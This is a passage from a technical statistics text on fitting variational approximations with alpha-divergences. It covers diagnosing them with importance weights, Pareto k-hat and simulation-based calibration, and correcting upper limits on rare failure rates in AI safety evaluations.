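One remedy for the funnel is to put $t$ on a grid of values and use variational inference only for the other parameters. *A Scalable Variational Bayes Approach to Fit High-dimensional Spatial Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) does this with the parameters that govern the spread and range of its spatial effects. On simulated yes-or-no and count data, its posteriors closely matched those from MCMC.

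When each harm category has one effect, a grid can replace the variational fit. Once $m$ and $t$ are fixed, the categories are independent, and each needs only a one-dimensional integral. With 200 values each for $m$ and $t$, 20 categories and 200 points per integral, the calculation takes 160 million evaluations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Models with overlapping groups, such as risk domains, templates and target models, don't separate like this and still need MCMC or an approximation.

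## Fitting a mass-covering approximation from samples

Most of the comparisons so far used the best possible fit under each divergence, computed from a formula or a long MCMC run. In a larger model, an optimizer has to find that fit gradually, using points drawn from the current approximation $q$. This works well for reverse KL, but mass-covering divergences depend most on regions where $q$ has little probability and few points are therefore drawn.

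### Why the average usually comes out too low

Apart from the two KLs, every alpha-divergence depends on an average over draws from $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w^{\alpha}\big],\qquad w=\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}.$$

At each step, the software draws values of $\theta$ from $q$, computes the importance weight $w$ at each, and adjusts $q$. Each draw influences the adjustment in proportion to $w^\alpha$. The weight is largest where $p$ is much higher than $q$, where draws are rarest.

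Suppose $q$ starts on the larger peak of the earlier posterior, in which a system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and has the same width as that peak. Almost every draw then has a weight $p/q$ of 0.9. The true average is 1, with the remaining 0.1 coming from the fault's peak, where the weight reaches 450 million at the centre. About 98% of the fault's probability lies at failure rates above one in 4,000, but only one draw in 650,000 lands there. With 200 draws per step, that happens in about one step out of 3,300. In the other steps, the weights are nearly equal, so the gradient is close to zero for every $\alpha$ and $q$ barely moves. When a draw does land near the fault, its weight is at least 725, more than the other 199 combined, so with $\alpha=1$ it largely determines the next update.

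The problem also occurs with a single peak. Suppose the posterior for the log failure rate has a standard deviation of 1, and $q$ has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior has 13.4% of its probability more than 1.5 from the centre, but $q$ has only 0.27% there. There is a 76% chance that none of 100 draws from $q$ lies that far out, and the average weight is then about 0.87 instead of 1. The estimate is still unbiased, because a few samples give an average far above 1, but most samples make the approximation look better than it is.

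### How heavy the tail of the weights is

Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, work out how often large weights occur when the posterior and the approximation are both normal with the same centre. At a draw that lies $z$ standard deviations of $q$ from the centre,

$$\ln w=\ln\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_p}+\frac{z^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right).$$

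If the posterior is wider than $q$, the weight grows exponentially with $z^2$, while the probability of such a draw shrinks exponentially with $z^2$. Together these give a power law. For large $t$, the probability that a weight exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha_*}$, where

$$\alpha_*=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2-\sigma_q^2}$$

is the tail index. The alpha-divergence is finite only for $\alpha$ below $\alpha_*$. If $q$ is at least as wide as the posterior, the weights have an upper bound and the problem disappears.

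In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the tail index is $1/(1-0.25)=1.33$. Forward KL is finite, but the divergence with $\alpha=2$ is infinite, even though every sample gives a finite estimate of it. The variance of $w^\alpha$ depends on the mean of $w^{2\alpha}$, so it is finite only when $\alpha$ is below half the tail index, which is 0.67 here. An analyst cannot simply choose a safe $\alpha$ in advance, because the index depends on the unknown posterior and changes whenever $q$ does.

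Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, use the inverse of the tail index, $k=1/\alpha_*$, to predict when fitting will fail. They simulated weights with power-law tails and found that for $k$ above 0.7, even the average of a million draws was far below the true mean. The number of draws needed for a small error grows like

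$$\exp\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-k)^2}\right),$$

a result they take from earlier work on importance sampling. The exponent is 2 at $k=0.5$ and 7.8 at $k=0.7$, so the expression rises from 7 to about 2,400. The formula leaves out a constant, so these are not actual numbers of draws, but their ratio means that $k=0.7$ requires over 300 times as many draws as $k=0.5$. The example above has $k=0.75$, which requires about 70 times more again. At $k=0.9$ the exponent is 90, and no computer could make enough draws.

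Raising the weights to the power alpha multiplies $k$ by alpha. Dhaka and colleagues therefore consider an alpha-divergence with positive alpha unreliable when

$$\max(1,\alpha)\times\hat k>0.7,$$

where $\hat k$ is the Pareto k-hat, an estimate of $k$. For $\alpha=2$, the limit on $\hat k$ is 0.35. An alpha below 1 does not relax the limit, probably because most software divides the weights by their sum and so has to estimate their mean as well.

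### Gradient noise and the number of unknowns

Even when the weights have an upper bound, the gradient estimate can be too noisy to use. Geffner and Domke (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, measure the noise with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared length of its estimate. The ratio is 1 when the estimate has no noise.

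For factorized normal distributions with the right means, reverse KL has a ratio of 1/3 for each parameter, regardless of how many parameters there are. For any other alpha, every additional parameter whose fitted variance is wrong multiplies the ratio by a number below 1. Suppose $q$ is twice as wide as the posterior for every parameter. Their formula then gives the number of draws that an alpha-divergence needs to match the ratio that reverse KL gets from one draw:

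| Unknowns | $\alpha=0.4$ | $\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 30 | 2,150 |
| 50 | 4,300 | 90 million |
| 128 | 4 billion | $7\times10^{20}$ |

A pooled model with 20 harm categories, an overall mean and a spread has 22 unknowns, so an evaluator could generate enough draws for $\alpha=0.4$ and perhaps for $\alpha=0.9$. With a separate effect for each of 128 tasks, neither value would be practical. Starting with a wide $q$ avoids infinite variance, but the noise still grows with the number of unknowns, as the table shows.

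The experiments are consistent with the formula. On normal targets, reverse KL converged in about 30 steps regardless of the number of parameters. With 128 parameters, optimization made almost no progress in 1,000 steps at any positive alpha that Geffner and Domke tried, even with 10,000 draws per step. In logistic regressions on real data, all alphas up to 0.3 worked with 4 unknowns. With 14 unknowns, $\alpha=0.3$ needed at least 1,000 draws per step, and with about 40 unknowns the optimizer hardly moved. Geffner and Domke tuned the step size for each setting, and using Adam, an optimizer that adapts step sizes, did not solve the problem.

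### From 1 to 50 dimensions

Dhaka and colleagues studied how hard a divergence is to estimate separately from how hard it is to minimize. They took normal targets with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of parameters, varied the number of parameters from 1 to 50, and computed the best factorized normal fit exactly. They then estimated each divergence from samples. The bias and variance of the estimates grew substantially with the number of parameters for forward KL and $\alpha=2$, but only moderately for reverse KL.

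The tail index formula helps to explain why. With several parameters, the direction in which the posterior is widest relative to $q$ determines the tail. For these targets, that gives:

| Unknowns | $k$ for the reverse-KL fit | $k$ for the forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The weights from the reverse-KL fit have the heavier tail in every row, but reverse KL is easier to estimate because it averages $\ln w$ rather than a power of $w$. The logarithm grows only with $z^2$, so its mean and variance are finite. Forward KL exceeds the 0.7 limit at six unknowns, but an optimizer that starts from the reverse-KL fit, as software often does, already exceeds it at four.

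Covering more of the posterior does not make the weights much better behaved in high dimensions. With 50 unknowns, the forward-KL fit has the right variance for each parameter, but it has twice the posterior's variance in 49 of the 50 principal directions and far too little in the other. When distance is measured across those 49 directions together, only about one draw in 900 from $q$ is as close to the centre as the median posterior draw.

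In less artificial tests, Dhaka and colleagues fitted a regression with heavy-tailed errors and eight standard posteriors with 5 to 90 unknowns. They started the mass-covering methods at the reverse-KL solution and used 200 draws per step for them, compared with 10 for reverse KL. They left the $\alpha=2$ divergence out of the results because it failed to converge at around 10 unknowns. At most step sizes, forward KL with normalizing flows converged only when there were two unknowns.

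Dhaka and colleagues also compared how well factorized normal fits predicted held-out data. Higher log likelihoods are better:

| Data set | Unknowns | MCMC | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 5 | −71.1 | −71.2 | −110 |
| arK | 7 | −32.4 | −34.3 | −35.2 |
| Mesquite | 8 | −1,681 | −2,512 | −∞ |
| NES 1996 | 11 | −412.9 | −412.8 | −2,140.5 |
| Diamonds | 26 | 22.1 | −2.6 | −3,196.6 |
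| Radon | 90 | −234.4 | −353.0 | −377.4 |

Forward KL did worse than reverse KL on all six, although on arK the difference was about the size of the error bars. The table does not show how much of the difference was caused by the optimizer. Even a perfect forward-KL fit can make predictions far too uncertain if it ignores correlations, as in the example of a failure rate made of two parts.

Dhaka and colleagues recommend mass-covering divergences and heavy-tailed families for easy posteriors with few unknowns. For problems with more unknowns, they recommend reverse KL with a more flexible family, or a change of parameters that makes the posterior easier to match. By default, they suggest a normalizing flow fitted with reverse KL and then corrected with importance weights. They did not test neural networks, so their advice may not apply to them.

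Evaluators of rare failures have reason to be wary of the first half of this advice. A heavy-tailed family can raise the limit enormously on the log scale, as the Student-t fit to the zero-failure posterior did. A variational fit is also seldom necessary for a model with very few unknowns, because a grid can usually handle it exactly.

### What each algorithm gives up

Li and Turner's Rényi bound is the basis of much of the software. In Minka's numbering, it is

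$$\frac1\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta,\text{data})}{q(\theta)}\right)^{\!\alpha}\right],$$

where $p(\theta,\text{data})$ is the likelihood times the prior. The software replaces the expectation with a sample average, and in the gradient it divides each $w^\alpha$ by the sum over all the draws. The posterior's unknown constant then cancels, and no draw can have a share above 1. The price is a biased gradient. In the extreme case of one draw per step, that draw's share is always 1, and the update is the same as for reverse KL whatever alpha the analyst chose. Geffner and Domke report that in high dimensions, biased methods often just minimize reverse KL. An evaluator could therefore set alpha to 0.9 and get a reverse-KL interval without any warning.

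Daudel, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders*, show that the same gradient is unbiased for a slightly different objective. With $N$ draws per step, this objective is

$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j^{\alpha}\right)\right],$$

where the weights now use $p(\theta,\text{data})$. For alpha between 0 and 1, it lies between the reverse-KL objective and the Rényi bound, and it rises towards the Rényi bound as $N$ grows. Standard convergence theory then applies, but the number of draws becomes part of the objective. Two analysts who use the same alpha with 10 and 1,000 draws are looking for different fits.

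Daudel and colleagues also give a reason to prefer an intermediate alpha. At $\alpha=1$, the signal-to-noise ratio for adjusting $q$ falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so more draws make the gradient less informative. For alpha strictly between 0 and 1, it rises as $\sqrt N$. In their example, $p$ and $q$ are normal with the same spread, but each of $d$ means is off by one standard deviation. For large $N$, the objective falls short of the log of the posterior's constant by about

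$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,d}{2}+\frac{e^{\alpha^2 d}-1}{2\alpha N}.$$

With ten unknowns, the second term is 11,000/$N$ at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$ it falls to 11/$N$, but the first term adds 2.5. With 50 unknowns, the second term is 268,000/$N$ even at $\alpha=0.5$. As the number of unknowns grows, a single weight comes to dominate the sum unless the number of draws grows exponentially with it. Daudel and colleagues conclude that the method is of limited use when one weight dominates.

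Black-box alpha, which Hernández-Lobato and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids extreme weights by handling one observation at a time. It writes $q$ as the prior times many copies of one simple factor, and takes the ratio of each observation's likelihood to that factor. These ratios stay close to 1 because a single observation changes the posterior only a little. The method minimizes a sum of the small mismatches between the factor and each likelihood, instead of the divergence from the whole posterior.

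Treating every trial as a separate observation can remove most of alpha's effect in a test without failures. The black-box alpha objective then differs from the reverse-KL objective by roughly $\alpha/2$ times the sum of the variances of the log ratios. After $n$ trials without failures, the failure rate is uncertain by about $1/n$, so each variance is of order $1/n^2$ and their sum is of order $1/n$. After 1,000 such trials, black-box alpha would give practically the same fit as reverse KL for any alpha between 0 and 1. An evaluator who treated all the trials in a category as one observation would get a different fit from the same data.

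The chi upper bound uses $\alpha=2$, which is equivalent to minimizing the variance of the importance weights. For $\alpha$ above 1, the Rényi formula gives an upper bound on the log of the posterior's normalizing constant. Standard variational inference gives a lower bound, so the two should bracket the true value. But most sets of samples underestimate the average of $w^2$, so an estimate of the upper bound can easily fall below the true value. Of the methods described here, this one needs the importance weights to have the lightest tails, and it is the one that failed at around 10 unknowns for Dhaka and colleagues.

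Wang and colleagues replace the weights with their ranks. In the default version of their tail-adaptive method, the draw with the largest weight counts fully, the second counts half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. Among 200 draws, the top one gets 17% of the total influence however large its weight is. As a result, the divergence that the method effectively minimizes changes at every step. Their proof that the expected influence stays finite covers exponents on the rank above −1, which excludes the suggested default of exactly −1. They report significant advantages over KL and ordinary alpha-divergences for Bayesian neural networks and for a reinforcement learning algorithm. Dhaka and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as forward KL in experiments on standard posteriors. Ranking the draws also cannot help if none of them lands on a second peak.

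Expectation propagation often needs no sampling. It approximates the likelihood of each observation or group with a simple factor. It then repeatedly replaces one factor with the exact likelihood, computes the mean and variance of the result, and updates the factor so that the approximation matches them. Each update minimizes a forward KL. In a model with one effect per harm category, this takes only a low-dimensional integral, which avoids heavy-tailed weights. However, the updates can cycle without converging, and matching each factor separately does not in general minimize the forward KL from the whole posterior.

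*Monotonic Alpha-divergence Minimisation for Variational Inference* (Daudel, Douc and Roueff, 2021) derives updates that never increase the divergence, for alpha above 0 and up to 1 in the numbering used here. For a normal $q$, one version sets the mean and variance to those of the compromise $p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha}$. If the posterior variance is 1 and the variance of $q$ starts at 0.25, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the fitted variance rises to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73 in the first three steps and continues towards 1. The compromise is closer to $q$ than the posterior is, so its mean and variance are easier to estimate from draws. The guarantee requires exact integrals, which samples only approximate. The method also works with mixtures of distributions, and Daudel et al. report better results than existing algorithms on several targets with more than one peak.

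### Choosing alpha

Recent studies have not found an alpha that works best in general. Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, trained small neural networks on two artificial data sets, with 750 combinations of settings for each. They measured the error of the predictions and an interval score that penalizes wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. On its own, alpha explained at most 1% of the variation in either measure, while the learning rate explained 9% to 13%. When interactions with other settings were included, alpha's share rose to between 30% and 67%, so its effect depends heavily on the other settings. The networks used between 1 and 25 draws per step, and the small numbers of draws may have weakened alpha's effect, since alpha does not change which fit is best when there is only one draw.

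On the data set with two inputs, an alpha near 1 gave the smallest prediction errors and an alpha near 0 gave the best interval scores. This would be useful to an evaluator, but the paper is inconsistent about which end of the scale is forward KL. According to the text, an alpha of 1 gives the usual reverse KL, so the better intervals would come from a divergence close to forward KL. The printed formula gives forward KL at 1, which would reverse that conclusion.

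Bsila, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression*, study regressions in which most coefficients are zero. They find that the best alpha depends on how many coefficients are nonzero, and that their methods perform about as well as the leading alternatives. Their alpha is 1 minus Minka's, which is the one used here. They derive one of their two algorithms for values of their alpha above 1, which are negative in Minka's numbering and even more mode-seeking than reverse KL, so their results are not simply evidence for mass-covering.

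Alpha has a different meaning in some recent work, and values cannot be converted between the two meanings. In *Soft Specialists*, Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026) train an ensemble of adapted language models and apply alpha to the likelihood that each model gives to each training example. When alpha is 0, every model has to fit all the data, and when it is 1, only the combined prediction matters. In their simplest example, a generalist gives two observations a likelihood of 0.3 each, while two specialists each give 0.9 to a different observation and 0.01 to the other. The specialists become more probable than the generalist once alpha exceeds about 0.56. When no single model fits the data, the ensemble can stay spread across specialists however much data there is. This spread may be a useful sign of conflicting examples, but an upper limit based on it is not one from the ordinary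 posterior. The same caution applies to black-box alpha, which has nearly the same objective when there are many observations.

A small $\alpha$ is a poor compromise for an evaluator. With normal distributions, a value below 0.5 always gives gradients with finite variance, but in the hidden-fault example even $\alpha=0.5$ barely moved the limit. An evaluator who wants more coverage can start from a wide $q$. In that example, 29% of the draws from a normal curve centred at a rate of one in 10,000, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, would land in the region around the fault. With a single unknown, the optimizer could then find the forward-KL fit, though the limit from that fit is still too low.

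Another useful check is to repeat the fit with ten times as many draws per step. If the fitted spread is larger, the first run had not reached the best fit for the stated alpha. If the spread stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the first run had reached it, because both runs may have missed the same peak.

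## Checking the interval and correcting it

Yao and colleagues consider the final value of a variational fit's objective almost useless for judging the fit, because it contains an unknown constant and changes with the way the analyst writes the model. Predictive scores on held-out data can also mislead. In their logistic regressions, more strongly correlated predictors made the factorized fit worse but raised its predictive score, because the outcomes became easier to predict. To check an upper limit, an evaluator can instead examine the importance weights, repeat the analysis on simulated data, or calculate a bound on the error.

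### Computing Pareto k-hat

The quickest check takes seconds. The analyst draws, say, 10,000 points from the approximation $q$, computes each point's importance weight, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest weights. K-hat is the estimate of that distribution's shape parameter $k$.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, recommend using the largest $3\sqrt S$ weights out of $S$, or the largest fifth if that is fewer, which means the top 300 for 10,000 draws. Their estimator also pulls k-hat towards 0.5, as if ten extra weights in the tail had given that value. This hardly matters with 300 weights, but 100 draws leave only 20 weights in the tail, and the value 0.5 then counts for a third of the estimate.

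Yao and colleagues consider the fit close to the posterior when the value is below 0.5, and imperfect but usable when it is between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases they recommend correcting the fit with the weights. When the value is above 0.7, they advise changing the fit or switching to MCMC.

These thresholds correspond to orders of the Rényi divergence from the posterior to the fit, because $k$ is one divided by the order at which that divergence becomes infinite. The order is the same number as Minka's alpha. At $k=0.5$, the divergence becomes infinite at order 2, and the variance of the weights is then infinite too. At $k=0.7$, the divergence becomes infinite at order 1.43. The weights always have a finite mean, so the true $k$ cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can.

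A high k-hat sometimes means only that the optimizer stopped too early. In a linear regression with 100 predictors, Yao and colleagues got a k-hat of 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the software's default rule. The first thing to try is therefore running the optimizer for longer.

### What a low k-hat leaves open

Vehtari and colleagues illustrate unstable weights with two exponential distributions, one three times as wide as the other. The posterior after a test without failures is also nearly exponential, so the same example shows how k-hat relates to the error in an upper limit. If $q$ is exponential and its width is a fraction $f$ of the posterior's, its upper limit is $f$ times the correct one, and $k=1-f$. A fit whose limit is half the correct one has a $k$ of 0.5, and one whose limit is a third of the correct one has a $k$ of 0.67, both within the usable range.

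The weights can correct such a fit only if some draws land above the true limit. Out of 10,000 draws, the expected numbers are:

| Width of $q$ relative to the posterior | $k$ | Above the exact 95% limit | Above the exact 99% limit | Above the exact 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.67 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| One half | 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Equal | 0 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Double | −1 | 2,236 | 1,000 | 316 |

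With $k=0.67$, about one draw would have to represent the top 5% of the posterior. The usual thresholds for $k$ are better suited to averages over the whole posterior than to limits far into its tail.

A fit that is too wide always does well on this test. In the exponential example, $k$ is −1 whether $q$ is twice or a hundred times as wide as the posterior. A low k-hat therefore does not rule out a uselessly high limit.

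The $k$ check can also reject a good limit. For a normal fit to the log rate after an evaluation with no failures, every divergence of order above 1 is infinite, so the true $k$ is 1. This applies to the reverse-KL fit, even though its 95% limit is only 5% too high.

Vehtari and colleagues suggest computing an additional k-hat for the quantity being estimated, $h(\theta)$. The analyst multiplies each weight by $h(\theta)$, or by $\sqrt{1+h(\theta)^2}$ if $h$ can be zero. For an upper limit, $h$ is 1 above the limit and 0 below it, so the multiplier is either 1 or about 1.41 and the tail of the weights keeps its shape. The additional k-hat therefore adds no new information, and counting the draws above the limit is more informative.

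Calculating k-hat for one rate at a time doesn't help either, because it requires the exact posterior of that rate, which the evaluator doesn't have. Yao and colleagues also prove that the $k$ of a single parameter is never larger than the joint $k$. In the eight-schools model, they found very small values for effects whose uncertainty the fit had overstated.

The most dangerous error that $k$ can fail to detect is a missed peak. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its probability in one narrow peak and 20% in another far away. A normal fit that settles on the larger peak has a weight of 0.8 at practically every draw, so $k$ is 0, as it would be for a perfect fit. The same would happen with the hidden fault described earlier, which 10,000 draws have a 98% chance of missing. Yao and colleagues recommend repeating the fit from widely scattered starting points, which can reveal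 a second peak.

Huggins and colleagues found that poor fits can have a low k-hat even when the posterior has no second peak. In a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients, a factorized fit with $\alpha=2$ had a k-hat of 0.34. Its covariance error was 0.72, on a scale where the posterior's spread is 0.93, and reweighting reduced the error to 0.11. On the eight-schools data, a fit with a k-hat of 0.40 had a larger error in its standard deviations than one with a k-hat of 0.55, but was more accurate after reweighting. So k-hat is a better guide to whether reweighting will work than to whether the limit from the uncorrected fit is accurate.

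### Simulating tests with a known failure rate

Simulation checks the whole procedure, including the optimizer. The analyst draws a failure rate from the prior, generates test results from it, fits the approximation to those results and records whether the true rate exceeds the stated limit, then repeats these steps many times. If the fit were exact, the true rate would exceed a 99% limit in 1% of the repetitions. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theory of the general method, which ranks the true value among draws from the fitted posterior and checks that every rank is equally likely.

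In 1,000 simulations, the true rate should exceed a correct 99% limit about 10 times, give or take 3. Twenty times would be a clear warning that the limit is too low. For a 99.9% limit, the expected number is 1, which is too few to judge by. Raising the expected number to 100 would take 100,000 simulations.

The check has to test the limit itself. The version that Yao and colleagues propose for variational fits tests whether the ranks are symmetric, which shows whether the centre of the fit is biased on average. A fit with the right centre but half the right width would pass. A test of whether all ranks are equally common would detect the wrong width, but it could easily miss an error confined to the top 1% of the ranks.

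The simulated data must also resemble the real data. With a flat prior and 1,000 trials, every number of failures from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so 1,000 simulations contain on average about one data set without failures. Almost all the others test the fit at failure rates much higher than those of rare harms.

Averaging over all the simulated data sets can hide a serious error. After a test without failures, a normal approximation with the same mean and variance as the rate's posterior gives a 99% limit of $3.33/n$ instead of $4.61/n$, and the true rate exceeds it 3.6% of the time. Data sets with few successes are as common as those with few failures, and for them the posterior is skewed the other way, so the limit is too high. Over all the data sets, the true rate exceeds the limit almost exactly 1% of the time, and an analyst who checked only this average would accept the approximation.

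A fit that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass on average. Modrák and colleagues show that checks based only on the parameters can never detect this fault, and recommend adding quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. In this case, checking only data sets with few failures would also detect it. The flat prior's 99% upper limit is a failure rate of 0.99, and any simulated system that passed 1,000 trials without a failure would have a true rate far below that.

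Selecting data sets in this way is valid because, with an exact fit, the true rate and the posterior draws have the same distribution given any particular data. The selection must use only the simulated test results. Selecting by the true rate would make the comparison invalid, since even an exact limit is too low more often for some true rates than for others.

Generating data takes much less computation than fitting, so the analyst can generate millions of data sets and fit only those with about as few failures as the real test. If there is a single rate and the real test had no failures, the selected data sets are all identical and one fit is enough. In that case, the true rates that generated them are draws from the exact posterior, and their 99th percentile is the correct limit.

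### Simulating from the posterior

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to focus the check on the real data. The method draws parameter values from the fitted posterior, generates new data from them, and fits the model again to the real and new data together. Bayesian updating implies that the original values should then look like draws from the second posterior.

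They tried this on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, fitted with MCMC. In 500 simulations from the prior, they found no problem with either the centred or the non-centred version. In 500 simulations conditioned on data with a small spread between groups, the centred version often overestimated that spread. When the data had a large spread, the non-centred version's distribution for the spread had too thin an upper tail. This second error would make an evaluator's predicted limit for an untested harm category too low.

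Simulating from the posterior can also be faster, because the prior may generate strange data that are slow to fit. For a model of lynx and hare populations, 250 simulations from the prior took 6.5 hours, and 500 from the posterior took 2.5 hours.

However, the posterior version can miss a hidden fault. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a biased method is very unlikely to stay consistent when it receives more data, but a fit that drops one peak can stay consistent because it behaves like a correct analysis with a prior that rules the fault out. None of the systems simulated from that fit would have the fault, so nothing in the simulated data would lead the second fit to it. Simulations from the original prior would include faulty systems. Among simulated data sets like the one in the hidden-fault example, the true rate would exceed the reverse-KL fit's 95% limit 14.5% of the time.

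### Using simulations to widen the interval

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use the check to correct the intervals. They simulate from the prior, find the factor by which the approximate intervals must widen to contain the true value as often as stated, and apply that factor to the real fit. When they deliberately made a normal posterior three times too narrow, the method recovered factors between 2.98 and 3.17. For the overall mean in the eight-schools model, with 1,000 simulated data sets, the factorized fit's 95% intervals needed widening by a factor of about 2.4. Part of that widening makes up for a centre that is too high in some data sets and too low in others.

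An evaluator of rare failures would have to adapt this. A factor averaged over the prior mostly reflects data with many failures, and widening an interval equally on both sides does not suit a skewed posterior. A simpler approach is to keep only the data sets with few failures and find the multiple of the stated limit that the true rate exceeds 1% of the time. For the normal fit above, that multiple is 1.38, with a random error of about 7% if 1,000 data sets are selected.

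Cai and colleagues warn against drawing the true values from the fitted posterior while keeping the original prior in the refits. In their example, the fitted posterior was already exact, and correcting it this way made it overconfident by reducing its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. The method of Säilynoja and colleagues avoids this problem because each refit includes the real data.

All these checks take a lot of computing time. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains that the simulation is nested, with an outer loop that generates data sets and an inner loop that samples from the fit to each one. At three minutes per fit, 1,000 fits take 50 hours on one machine, which may be longer than a single MCMC run on the real data. The fits can run in parallel, and Cai and colleagues point out that one adjustment can be used for many data sets. The checks therefore make most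 sense for a lab that uses the same model to evaluate many systems.

### Bounding the error

Huggins and colleagues derive guarantees that need no simulated data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the 2-Wasserstein distance between $q$ and $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, their means differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and so do their standard deviations for each parameter.

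The distance itself is too hard to compute, so they bound it with

$$W_2(q,p)\;\le\; C(q)\,\big[e^{D_2}-1\big]^{1/4},$$

where $C(q)$ depends on the fourth moments of $q$, and $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. The quantity in brackets is the variance of the importance weights. $D_2$ is in turn at most twice the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the log of the posterior's normalizing constant, both of which the software can estimate.

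This works only if both distributions have finite moments and $D_2$ is finite, which usually rules out normal approximations. Huggins and colleagues use Student-t distributions with 40 degrees of freedom by default. They fit one approximation to tighten the upper bound and another to tighten the lower bound, and continue only if k-hat is at most 0.7, because otherwise the estimate of the upper bound is unreliable.

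The guarantees are very loose. For the non-centred eight-schools model, the actual error was 0.14 in the means and 0.03 in the standard deviations, but the bound was 15. That is larger than the spread of the posterior itself, which was 9.7. A nearly perfect fit to the regression with two correlated coefficients had errors of about 0.01 and a bound of 0.39. The bounds are loose partly because they scale with the fourth root of the variance of the weights, so halving a bound means reducing that variance sixteenfold.

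The paper states no bound for upper limits, but $D_2$ gives one directly. Suppose $q$ puts probability $b$ above some rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the posterior's probability above that rate is at most

$$b+\sqrt{\big(e^{D_2}-1\big)\,b\,(1-b)}.$$

An evaluator can therefore choose a $b$ small enough to bring this total down to 5%, and read the limit from $q$ at that level. If the log rate has a normal fit with a standard deviation of 1, the two best results of Huggins and colleagues would lead to these adjustments:

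| Bound on $D_2$ | Level of $q$ that guarantees 95% | Increase in the limit | Level of $q$ that guarantees 99.9% | Increase in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 96.4% | 1.2 times | 99.987% | 1.8 times |
| 1.6 | 99.94% | 4.9 times | 99.999975% | 6.9 times |

The first row would be good enough for most purposes. The second is safe but would need roughly five to seven times as many clean trials to meet the same release threshold.

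Even this guarantee depends on estimates from draws of $q$. If no draw lands near a hidden fault, all the weights look equal, the estimate of $D_2$ is zero, and the fit appears perfect under the bound. Like k-hat, the bound must be computed after a search for other peaks.

### Reweighting the draws

The simplest correction reuses the weights from the k-hat calculation. The analyst sorts the draws by failure rate and finds the rate above which 5% of the total weight lies. A few huge weights can make this result unstable, so Vehtari and colleagues first replace the largest weights with the values expected for their ranks under the fitted generalized Pareto distribution, capped at the largest original weight. This reduces random error but adds a small bias.

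Reweighting can correct the width, skew and correlations of a fit wherever it has enough draws. Huggins and colleagues found that it reduced the error in the means from 0.14 to 0.04 for the non-centred eight-schools fit, which had a k-hat of 0.55, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.40 for the centred fit, which had a k-hat of 0.88.

For an upper limit, it is best to start from a fit that is wider than the posterior. In the exponential example, a fit twice as wide as the posterior puts 316 of 10,000 draws above the exact 99.9% limit, compared with 10 for a perfect fit. Little precision is lost, since the weighted draws are about as informative as 7,500 draws from the posterior.

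Heavy tails put more draws at high failure rates, which made some uncorrected limits far too high but helps when the draws are reweighted. Yao and colleagues mention that one could find the usual normal fit and then replace it with a Student-t distribution. The earlier Student-t fit to a test without failures had a 99.9% limit more than 30 times too high. But about 3% of its draws lie above the exact limit and the weights are bounded, so reweighting 10,000 draws would typically bring the limit within 2% of the exact one. A mass-covering fit can therefore be a good source of draws even when its own limit is useless, at least when there are few unknowns. With many unknowns, a few weights would again dominate the estimate.

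### Correcting the covariances

A factorized fit often gets the means right but loses the correlations. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, recover them by asking how the fitted means respond to a small change in the posterior. If one multiplies the posterior density by $e^{t\theta_j}$, the exact mean of $\theta_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_i]\Big|_{t=0}=\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_i,\theta_j).$$

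The linear-response method computes the same derivative for the variational means and uses it as the covariance. This requires solving a system of linear equations at the optimum rather than refitting the model for every parameter.

The correction is exact for a normal posterior, because a factorized reverse-KL fit to one always has the right means. In the earlier example of a failure rate made of two parts, it would raise the variance of each part from 0.19 to 1 and recover the correlation, including its sign. The 95% limit would then be correct for both positive and negative correlations, which no choice of alpha achieved.

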